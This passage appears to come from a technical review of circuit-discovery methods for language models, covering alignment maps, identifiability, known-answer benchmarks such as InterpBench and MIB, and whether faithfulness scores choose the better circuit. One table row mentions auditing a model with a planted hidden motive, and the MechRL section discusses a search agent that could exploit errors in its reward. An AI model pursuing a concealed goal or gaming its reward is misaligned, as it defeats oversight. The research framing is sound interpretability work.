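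*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) checked every alternative in pretrained models, but only within groups of 12 neurons. The questions take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Yavuz patched in the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the final one.

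Yavuz then patched all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, and so calls the comparison exploratory. The pattern is still to be expected, because the neurons' effects roughly add up and many different combinations can overcome a small lead. These subsets may therefore be different ways of overcoming the same lead rather than rival mechanisms.

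### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Distributed alignment search has more freedom than a search over neurons, because it effectively rotates the space of activations before making a swap. A still more general search could use any invertible map φ. It would apply φ to the base and source activations, replace part of the base's result with the source's, and use the inverse map to turn the mixture back into an activation:

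new activation = φ⁻¹(part of φ(source), rest of φ(base))

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any such map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
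- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The alignment map works like a lookup table. Because the activations preserve all the information in the input, a mixture of two activations can still identify the base input and the value that came from the source input. The inverse map can then send each mixture to an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts, so the perfect alignment comes mostly from the map.

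Sutter and colleagues tested this on the IOI task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. For φ, they trained reversible neural networks with up to eight layers. With eight layers, IIA was nearly perfect even when the language models had random weights and couldn't do the task, so the fifth condition isn't needed in practice. With linear maps, IIA came close to perfect only at the end of training and roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy, which suggests that the linear score depended on what the model had learned.

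The theorem guarantees that an alignment exists, but not that a search will find it or that it will work on new data. When the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences, IIA was low. On another task, comparing pairs of vectors, IIA for one of the three algorithms stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for that algorithm.

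### Restricting the maps

One response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a higher IIA justifies.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a different reason for restricting the maps. It accepts that a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the right map would let someone control the output as the algorithm predicts. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures are both matching or both non-matching. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the same method should work when arrows replace some of the pictures. An alignment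 that holds only for the pictures used to find it can't support that prediction.

By this standard, the failure on new names counts heavily against the non-linear maps. It also suggests that a better objective for an alignment search is IIA on inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs.

A linear map can also make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no connection to later layers. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that combines the two makes it look as if the model uses "is" after men and "are" after women. This resembles the copying network that Makelov and colleagues devised, except that the model normally uses the direction that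 controls the output. The paper proves that a linear map can create such a variable whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. The researchers also trained a map that created one for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B.

Nobody would believe a model chooses verbs this way, so the mistake is harmless. Their other example is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B can add two-digit numbers, and it might do this using a variable that records whether to carry a 1. If it does, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find such a variable with rotations, but a slightly more flexible linear map produced the predicted change.

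The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map used, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model could have compensated, so this isn't conclusive. But the researchers could also train the same kind of map to change the answer by numbers other than 10, which carrying a 1 can't explain. Together, the results strongly suggest that the map had constructed the variable. The rotation search's negative result was probably correct, although the paper proves that even rotations can create such variables under stricter conditions.

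To detect the problem, the researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For a real feature, verb agreement with singular and plural subjects, the same direction separated the inputs and changed the output. For the two suspect variables, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

### Thousands of reasonable searches

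Researchers rarely find every perfect explanation. They usually run one search with one set of choices, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined how much the result depends on those choices. Working on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Mahale varied seven of them:

- the objective for scoring edges;
- the ablation method;
- the kind of partner prompt;
- the metric for evaluating the circuit;
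- the threshold that determines the circuit's size;
- the version of the prompt;
- the random seed, which selects the sentences.

Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 4%, which is low partly because the circuits differed in size. About a third had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and circuits of those two sizes can't overlap by more than 0.1%.

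Mahale also used a program to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement named the part of the network that contributed most and described the size of the circuit. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the statements still differed in 27% of pairs, versus 38% for random circuits.

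These differences would matter less if the circuits all did the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues for this possibility. It found that changing the statistics of the prompts can produce structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation. Mahale tested this possibility by checking which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa was 0.015, so they agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

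That is true of the whole collection, but many of the circuits couldn't do the task. The smallest were right about 51% of the time, close to guessing between two names, and circuits that are guessing can't agree much more than chance. The most accurate were right about 95% of the time and agreed on about 92% of sentences, although their few mistakes mostly fell on different sentences. Mahale's results show that reasonable choices can lead to contradictory reports about one model and task, but not that circuits with perfect scores would disagree as much.

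### What a search should return

If a network runs one particular algorithm, identifying it requires evidence that rules out the others. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that identifiability is a precondition for claims about which algorithm a network runs. Identifiability also matters in practice, because two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may lead to different predictions about a new one.

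Choosing the simplest explanation helps only sometimes. {A, C} and {B, C} are equally simple, and because A and B are interchangeable, no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between the two sets. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also questions whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Others think that a family of explanations is enough. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* takes this view of circuits. There is a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with either of two equally good explanations.

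This position needs a rule for deciding which explanations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal definition of equivalence and proves a link between equivalent interpretations and similar internal representations. Whether two explanations are equivalent also depends on what people want to know. For example, {A, C} and {B, C} predict the same output on a normal run, but only {A, C} gives reason to expect that A matters.

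*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this dependence explicit by treating explanations as statistical estimates. A researcher first specifies which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. The best explanation e has the lowest expected error over the questions q:

L(e) = E[error between the network's answer to q and e's answer to q]

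The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest L. This definition applies to IIA because IIA equals 1 − L when the questions are all the possible swaps and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1.

Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to test each finding against rival hypotheses, including networks with random weights like those used to check fuzzing scores. If B random networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

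p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. Every layer did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in randomly initialised versions of the model. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value in such a comparison is 1/21, or about 0.048.

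This test would also have exposed the eight-layer alignment maps, which scored almost perfectly on random networks. But it can't choose between two good explanations of a trained network, which requires more tests. Méloux and colleagues give the example of two components, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. On normal runs, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all score perfectly. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, whereas {B} predicts 0. The same intervention on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}.

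They recommend reporting all the remaining explanations until further interventions distinguish between them. For a search, this means returning a set of candidates and using the remaining compute on interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ. The right interventions are obvious in a network with two components, but nobody yet has a general way to find them in a large network, where a backup may become active only on certain prompts.

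## Do the scores find mechanisms that are known in advance?

When several explanations get a perfect score, the score can't show which one the network uses. To get around this, researchers can build a network around a mechanism they chose in advance, run a search on it and compare the result with that mechanism. The value of this test depends on how sure they can be that the network uses the mechanism they built in.

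### Where answer keys come from

The most certain answer keys come from Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023. It compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, into transformer weights that run them. The weights are not trained, so the programmer knows what every component computes.

The drawback is that compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that features never have to share the same space. A search could do well on such a network mainly by finding the nonzero parts. The correct answer also still depends on the ablation used, as Miller and colleagues' compiled example showed.

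FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2023, uses descriptions in words as its known answers, instead of circuits. A tool sends inputs to a hidden function, receives the outputs and must describe the function. Suppose the function doubles even numbers and returns odd ones unchanged. A tool that tries only even numbers will report that the function doubles every number, and comparing that report with the known description will reveal the mistake. But FIND can't be used to test a circuit, because a correct description of what a function does doesn't show how a network would compute it.

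Circuits that people found earlier come from ordinary trained models, but nobody knows whether they are right. The IOI circuit failed its discoverers' hardest test of completeness, so a search scored against it would be penalized for finding an edge that the circuit is missing.

### Training a network around a circuit

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to implement known circuits, which makes them a compromise between compiled and ordinary networks. Of the 86 transformers, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

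The training method first assigns each step of the program to one of the network's components. It then performs the swaps used to measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and penalizes the network whenever its output differs from the program's, so the network is trained directly to score well on IIA.

However, this training never swaps the values of components with no assigned step. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up the outputs of three components. The assigned component outputs 3x + 2, and the other two output x and −x. Every swap of the assigned component has the predicted effect, yet swapping just one of the others changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the values of unassigned components and penalize any change in the output. They trained the 16 main networks until, on validation data, every swap of an assigned component had the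 predicted effect and no swap of an unassigned one changed the answer.

The resulting weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, and ACDC seems to find the circuits harder to recover than Tracr's. But the answer key has some limits:

- A component outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, since swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Under zero ablation, components outside the circuit did affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.
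- The training swaps whole heads and MLP layers, so it doesn't directly control which edges the network uses. Geng and colleagues found that copying only the edges listed in the key can leave out contributions that the circuit's components make. They kept every outgoing edge of those components instead.
- Each network is very small and does only one task.

A method that fails the benchmark might still give faithful results on the largest language models, although Gupta and colleagues regard passing it as a minimum requirement. They found that the gradients in the benchmark's networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the swaps worked perfectly. A method that relies on gradients could therefore fail for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models.

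### Early comparisons

The first comparisons mostly used circuits that people had already found. Conmy and colleagues treated the search as classifying each part of the network as inside or outside the published circuit. ACDC recovered most of the published circuits, as did Subnetwork Probing, an older method that uses gradients to learn which components to keep. Neither was clearly better, and both tended to miss IOI's negative name movers. On toy models, ACDC with zero ablation recovered the whole circuit.

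Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) gives each edge an adjustable gate and trains the gates to preserve the model's output with few edges. It exactly recovered the circuits of two Tracr models, which are compiled from known programs. This shows that the method can work, but two models are a very small sample, and compiled models are an easy kind of network.

Later results on human-found circuits are mixed. *IBCircuit* (2026) presents a method that beat ACDC on the IOI task but did worse on Greater-Than, perhaps because many different years are correct answers in that task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in earlier work on IOI, different combinations of metric and prompt corruption method each picked out a different, incomplete set of heads.

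The results of Khadka's *MechRL* look much better. On six behaviours that its search had not trained on, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that people had named. But this score ignores unnecessary components, and the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges. A random set of 500 edges has 1,000 ends, more than six for each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers, so it would touch nearly all of them. If one edge is enough for a component to count as found, random circuits would score very high. Khadka's other checks are more informative. Ablating the circuits destroyed the behaviours, and random circuits of the same size were unfaithful.

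### A score below chance

Mueller and colleagues trained one network to do the IOI task with a known circuit, using InterpBench's training method, as a known-answer test in their benchmark, MIB. For each search method, they calculated AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a true edge above a false one. The table compares each method's AUROC with its CMD (0 is best) on GPT-2 small's IOI task.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | CMD on GPT-2 small |
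|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with partner prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

EAP-IG-inputs blends the two prompts' embeddings, while EAP-IG-activations blends the activations at each layer, which takes more compute. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep, using a loss that penalizes both the number of edges and the KL divergence from the full model.

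Exact patching had the best CMD but the worst AUROC, at 0.28. A ranking with no information would score about 0.5, so this one was mostly backwards. Reversing it would have given an AUROC of about 0.72.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact patching doesn't always do best. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples than the other methods. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing together. A search misses heads A and B in the toy model for this second reason. But the second reason can't be the whole explanation, because EAP also scores edges separately and reached 0.73. Uniform gradient sampling evaluates many edges at once and did only slightly better than EAP.

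Across the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between achieving a good CMD and finding the right circuit is about zero (−0.03). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the table's two columns describe different networks and one method's result on one network strongly affects the correlation. Without exact patching, the correlation rises to about 0.35. Exact patching may simply suit GPT-2 small better than the network with the known circuit. On the same task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs.

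Using a single network also makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. The random ranking scored 0.44, although its expected score is 0.5, so there is little reason to think that a method with an AUROC of 0.78 is really better at finding circuits than one with 0.73.

### Comparing vectors without intervening

The other surprise in the table is information flow routes, a method from Ferrando and Voita (2024). It doesn't patch anything or use a partner prompt. It compares the vector that one component writes with the vector that a later component reads, and treats similarity as a sign that the first contributed to the second. If a(u) is the output of component u and a(v) is the input of component v, the importance of the edge is

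max(‖a(v)‖ − ‖a(v) − a(u)‖, 0), divided by the sum of this quantity over every component that feeds v

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose v = (3, 1), the sum of (3, 0) from one component and (0, 1) from another. The first component gets 4 − 1 = 3 and the second gets 4 − 3 = 1, so their importances are 75% and 25%.

This method tied with EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit but did far worse on GPT-2 small. A plausible reason is that it ranks edges highly for any large contribution, whether or not it is relevant to the task. GPT-2 small also processes grammar, spelling and topic while it chooses a name, so edges that carry this information will rank highly too. The network with the known circuit only does the IOI task, so a large contribution there is more likely to be relevant. If this explanation is right, the known-circuit test overstates how well the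 method would do on an ordinary model, and its CMD on GPT-2 small is a better guide.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, had a similar result with a method called CircuitLasso. It is a form of activation matching: it predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components, and the edges with substantial weights form the circuit. If X holds the activations and A the weights, the search minimizes

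‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where the second term pushes most weights to zero. The search never changes an activation to see what happens.

Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 InterpBench networks and counted the edges that differed from the answer key.

| Method | Average number of wrong edges | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 34 seconds |

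On 11 of the 16 smaller networks, CircuitLasso and EAP-IG made exactly the same number of errors. Most of the errors were missing edges.

This is a remarkable result for a search without interventions, since correlated components don't necessarily influence each other. But correlation may be an unusually good guide to influence in InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues explain that the penalty on unassigned components tends to make them constant across the task's inputs, and a constant doesn't correlate with anything. An ordinary language model has many components that vary together without influencing each other. When Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They call this a spurious correlation and think it probably came from words that often occur in the same sentences.

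### Sixteen networks instead of one

InterpBench compared the methods on its 16 main networks. ACDC was significantly better than Subnetwork Probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), a difference that had not shown up in tests on human-found circuits. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly, and plain EAP did poorly.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran these methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. They also measured CMD on the same networks, which avoids the main problem with the MIB comparison. In the table, AUROC and CMD are means, and the middle columns are medians for circuits capped at the true circuit's number of edges.

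| Method | AUROC | Share of chosen edges that were true | Share of true edges found | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 71% | 56% | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 58% | 58% | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.896 | 60% | 59% | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.847 | 50% | 47% | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.819 | 50% | 36% | 0.138 |

ACDC's result casts doubt on one reading of MIB, that exact interventions are a bad way to find circuits. ACDC also patches edges exactly, but it keeps its earlier deletions in place, so it is in effect a search for faithfulness, one edge at a time. Its success is consistent with Mueller and colleagues' suspicion that testing edges separately causes problems. But Tan and colleagues didn't test edges separately with exact patching on their networks, so the difference from MIB's result could also come from the networks or the number of examples.

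The middle columns show why a search can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still recover the circuit poorly. In the median network, only 5.7% of the edges belong to the true circuit. Suppose a network has 300 edges, 18 of them true, and a search ranks 18 false edges first, then the 18 true ones, then the rest. Each true edge ranks ahead of 264 of the 282 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.94, but a circuit made of the top 18 edges would contain no true ones. The real searches did much better than that, but even the best missed about two-fifths of the true edges when limited to as many edges as the true circuit has.

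AUROC also depends on which points researchers use to draw the curve. MIB calculates it from circuits of ten fixed sizes, the smallest with 0.1% of the network's edges. In a network with 262 edges, the three smallest sizes allow at most one edge. When Tan and colleagues used these ten sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median. When they used every available threshold, as in the table, ACDC had the highest median, and another method's median fell from 0.950 to 0.887.

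On these networks, faithfulness and recovery were mostly correlated. Tan and colleagues also report average precision, which is higher when a ranking puts true edges near the top and is a better measure than AUROC when true edges are rare. Across the eight methods they compared, the rank correlation between average precision and CMD was about 0.7, counting a low CMD as good. This is much more encouraging than the MIB table, although eight methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

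One exception was the edge version of Subnetwork Probing, which had the second-best CMD of the eight methods but a lower AUROC than EAP, whose CMD was more than three times as high. Subnetwork Probing optimizes its circuits to preserve the model's behaviour, so it naturally scores better on a measure of preserved behaviour than on an independent check.

### Learning from the answer key

Tan and colleagues also tried making recovery the objective. They trained a graph neural network, a model that passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to the circuit. They trained it on 25 networks with known circuits and tested it on the other 16. Its median AUROC was 0.946 with MIB's ten sizes, competitive with the other methods, but its circuits were much less faithful, with a CMD of 0.179.

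The search didn't memorize the answers, since the networks in the test were new. But they came from the same training procedure as the first 25, and a learned search could be picking up marks that the procedure leaves on its circuits. We don't know whether the search would work on a model such as GPT-2, and it would be hard to find out because there is no answer key for GPT-2. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks with built-in circuits.

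### Higher scores without an answer key

Much of the recent work on circuit search has aimed to improve faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the edge scores from four methods. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, CPR, which is higher when circuits perform the task better, was 2.43 for this combined method and 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs.

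Another entry came from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They noticed that EAP-IG can give an edge a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. They recalculated the scores on many resamples, discarded edges whose sign was unstable, and replaced the usual greedy choice of edges with an exact optimization. Their method's CMD on GPT-2 small was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs. But it did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14.

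The gains in CMD are poor evidence that the submitted methods find better circuits. In the original MIB results, the methods with a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 on GPT-2 small had AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.81. The published results don't include an AUROC on the known circuit for any of the submitted methods. These methods may well find better circuits, and discarding unstable edges seems a sensible way to avoid choosing edges by luck.

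### Known-answer tests for each objective

The table lists the strongest known-answer test described so far for each objective, and the last column shows whether the answer key was a circuit. For contrastive scores and practical use, it wasn't, so those results can't show how well either objective finds known circuits. Someone may have tested that elsewhere.

| Objective | Known-answer test | Result | Was the key a circuit? |
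|---|---|---|---|
| Matching activations, circuits | CircuitLasso on 17 InterpBench networks | 3.16 wrong edges on average, close to EAP-IG's 2.98 | Yes |
| Matching activations, SAEs | Artificial activations with 3,200 known features | From almost none to 99.9% of the features recovered, depending on the SAE | No, a list of features |
| Effect of ablation, measured exactly | Exact patching on MIB's network | AUROC of 0.28, below chance | Yes |
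| Effect of ablation, estimated | EAP-IG on 16 networks | Mean AUROC of 0.949 | Yes |
| Faithfulness | ACDC on 16 networks | Mean AUROC of 0.956, with 56% of true edges found at the right size | Yes |
| Completeness | None of the tests above measured it separately | Unknown | No test found |
| Contrastive scores | Correct labels with some deleted or extra ones added | Balanced accuracy and AUROC failed, while F1 and correlation passed | No, a set of labels |
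| Learned judge | Descriptions of components in 84 transformers that implement known programs | Good agreement with people, with a kappa of 0.75, when the judge could see the right answer | Yes, but only for grading descriptions |
| Practical use | Audits of a model with a planted motive | 12–15% won with a natural language autoencoder and under 3% without, when agents had no training data to search | No, a motive |

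## Does a higher faithfulness score pick the better circuit?

On networks with built-in circuits, search methods that scored well on faithfulness also tended to recover more of the true edges. That result compares whole methods, but a search has to choose repeatedly between two circuits of similar size. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues measured how often the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is the wrong choice.

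### What counts as a wrong choice

The components left in a circuit after ablation still receive input from the ablated ones, so ablation doesn't isolate the circuit as it should. Suppose a circuit for the Mary and John sentence keeps a name mover head but leaves out an earlier head that the name mover reads from. The name mover then receives a replacement value, the earlier head's output on some other prompt, and computes something it wouldn't have in the intact network. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. They worry that a circuit can score well because it happens to suit the replacement values.

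To detect this they need a second measure, which they call Q. They run the circuit on 100 new prompts, filling in the missing edges with activations from three other prompts in turn, and count how often its top answer matches the intact model's, including the model's mistakes. (On Greater-Than, any year later than the starting year counts.) Their main faithfulness score, F, is the negative KL divergence from the model's output on a different 100 prompts, so higher is better. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower, the score misranks the pair when

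Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

The two circuits always have the same size, so neither wins just by keeping more of the network.

### Edited circuits

In the first experiment, which involves no search, Geng and colleagues took 14 reference circuits, four from published studies of pretrained models and ten from InterpBench. They made edited versions of each by replacing some of its components with the same number from outside the circuit. The replacements ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit. The table shows how often KL faithfulness misranked two edited circuits for the pretrained models.

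| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, faithfulness scores under zero ablation picked the better circuit slightly less often than chance. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often than the other circuit. In one InterpBench network, 129 of 180 edited circuits outscored the network's built-in mechanism under zero ablation, although they agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

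Resampling looks much better. Across all 14 tasks, Geng and colleagues made 2,399 comparisons between a reference circuit and an edited version of it. KL faithfulness under resampling misranked only 81 of them, and the circuit it wrongly ranked higher was always less than five points worse.

### Circuits from real searches

They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the edge version of Subnetwork Probing 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, which produced 1,680 circuits, all cut to the size of the reference. The next table compares circuits that the same method found for the same pretrained-model task. The figure in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, when selecting by the score gave the worse circuit.

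| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Misranking is more common here than among the edited circuits, probably because the candidates are more alike. EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling, but most of its misrankings came from two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. Its circuits averaged 98.1% on Q for IOI and 99.7% for Greater-Than, so they differed little in score within each task.

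Changing the metric didn't help much. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, logit difference 16.4%, and probability difference (the probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones) 17.6%. The metrics also tend to misrank the same pairs. Across the three kinds of ablation, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. Independent errors would have produced about 370 such cases. A majority vote among the three would still have been wrong in 25% of comparisons, hardly better than the 27–29% for each metric alone.

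### Restoring the context

To test whether context distortion causes these mistakes, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. In each pair, the better circuit scored at least half a point higher on Q, but KL divergence favoured the worse one on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the missing signals to both circuits, using the values those edges carry in the intact model. Without changing the circuits themselves, they checked whether the better one now scored higher.

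They grouped the missing edges by the component they feed into, restored between 5% and 80% of the eligible groups, and tried ten random subsets at each level. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one subset corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and the new ones. In 60 cases, a subset at the 5% level was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. Using activations from real prompts evidently doesn't prevent these mistakes, because 49 of the 50 made under resampling were among the 96 corrected.

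The figure of 96 is less impressive than it sounds, because each case had up to 50 attempts. If a random subset had a 10% chance of reversing a ranking, and the attempts were independent, 99.5% of cases would succeed at least once within 50 attempts. Testing the subset on new prompts rules out the possibility that the reversal was a fluke of particular sentences, but it doesn't show that restoring the context generally favours the better circuit. To judge that, we would want to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. Their experiment does show that the ranking can depend on a few signals from outside both circuits.

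### How good is the yardstick?

All the misranking rates depend on Q, which uses resampling and is therefore another faithfulness score with a different metric. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but it doesn't by itself show that the resampling ranking is right.

Q also counts only the top answer. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 52% and John 48%. One circuit gives Mary 49% and John 51%, and another gives Mary 90% and John 10%. The KL divergence is 0.002 for the first and 0.47 for the second, but only the second has the same top answer as the model. By the definition above, KL divergence misranks the two circuits, yet most people would say the first is closer to what the model does.

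Many of the differences are also tiny. Among the search results for pretrained models, the median loss from a misranking under resampling was 0.67 points, and only 36 of 959 misrankings lost five points or more. On IOI, Q comes from 300 answers, so 0.67 points is two answers. Two circuits would have this gap if they differed on six answers and one matched the model on four of them while the other matched on two. A split at least that uneven would happen 69% of the time by chance, so for many of these pairs it is unclear which circuit is better.

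Choosing the better of two circuits also means little on the Docstring task, because both usually disagree with the model. The reference circuit matches the model on only 34% of answers, and the circuits from the four searches averaged between 28% and 37%. Still, leaving the task out only slightly lowers the overall misranking rate for KL divergence under resampling, from 18.0% to 16.8%.

Geng and colleagues anticipate some of these objections, pointing out that Q is high for most of the reference circuits (99% for IOI and at least 97% for the ten from InterpBench) and falls as they damage the circuits. Replacing 5% of the IOI circuit lowers Q to 95% on average, and replacing 20% lowers it to 66%. They accept that matching the distribution and matching the top answer can rank circuits differently, and ask whether this leads to worse choices in practice. They also accept that a circuit can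 match the model's answers without being its mechanism, so they claim only that the score fails to pick the circuit that behaves more like the model.

That narrower claim is well supported for zero ablation, where the losses are often far too large to be noise. For resampling, the evidence suggests that the score can be used to reliably reject badly damaged circuits but is poor for choosing among several good ones. A search has to choose among good circuits near the end, when it selects one to report.

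### An agent rewarded for faithful circuits

A search that learns from its score has more opportunity to exploit these errors. In MechRL, which Khadka published in May 2026, an agent starts with 3,000 of GPT-2 small's edges and learns by reinforcement which ones to delete. It can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at a time, or every remaining edge out of one component, and it has at most 150 moves. After each move, one run of the model gives the new faithfulness,

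f = 1 − KL / KL with every edge cut

so 1 is a perfect match. If k of the K = 3,000 edges remain, the circuit is worth

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

and the reward for a move is the change in Φ. The first term rewards small circuits. The second penalizes the agent only if faithfulness is below a target, τ. Khadka set w to 1 and λ to 5, and made τ the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges together, which differs between behaviours.

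One behaviour is a simple syllogism, in which the model must infer that a statement is true because it matches another true statement. The faithfulness target is 0.93. Before training on this behaviour, the agent returned a circuit with 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826, so Φ was 0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09, barely better than deleting nothing. After 80 rounds of training, it returned a circuit with 290 edges and a faithfulness of 0.92, and Φ rose to 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. With these weights, losing 0.01 of faithfulness still raises Φ if it lets the agent delete more than 150 edges, although Khadka describes the target as a near-hard constraint.

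The agent trained on twelve behaviours, four wordings each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. Khadka then tested it on seven others: gendered pronouns, subject–verb agreement, acronyms, two kinds of syllogism, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Khadka wanted the agent to learn a way of searching that carries over to new behaviours, and to some extent it did. Agents trained from scratch on the new behaviours mostly kept larger circuits than this agent did, even with more than twice as much training.

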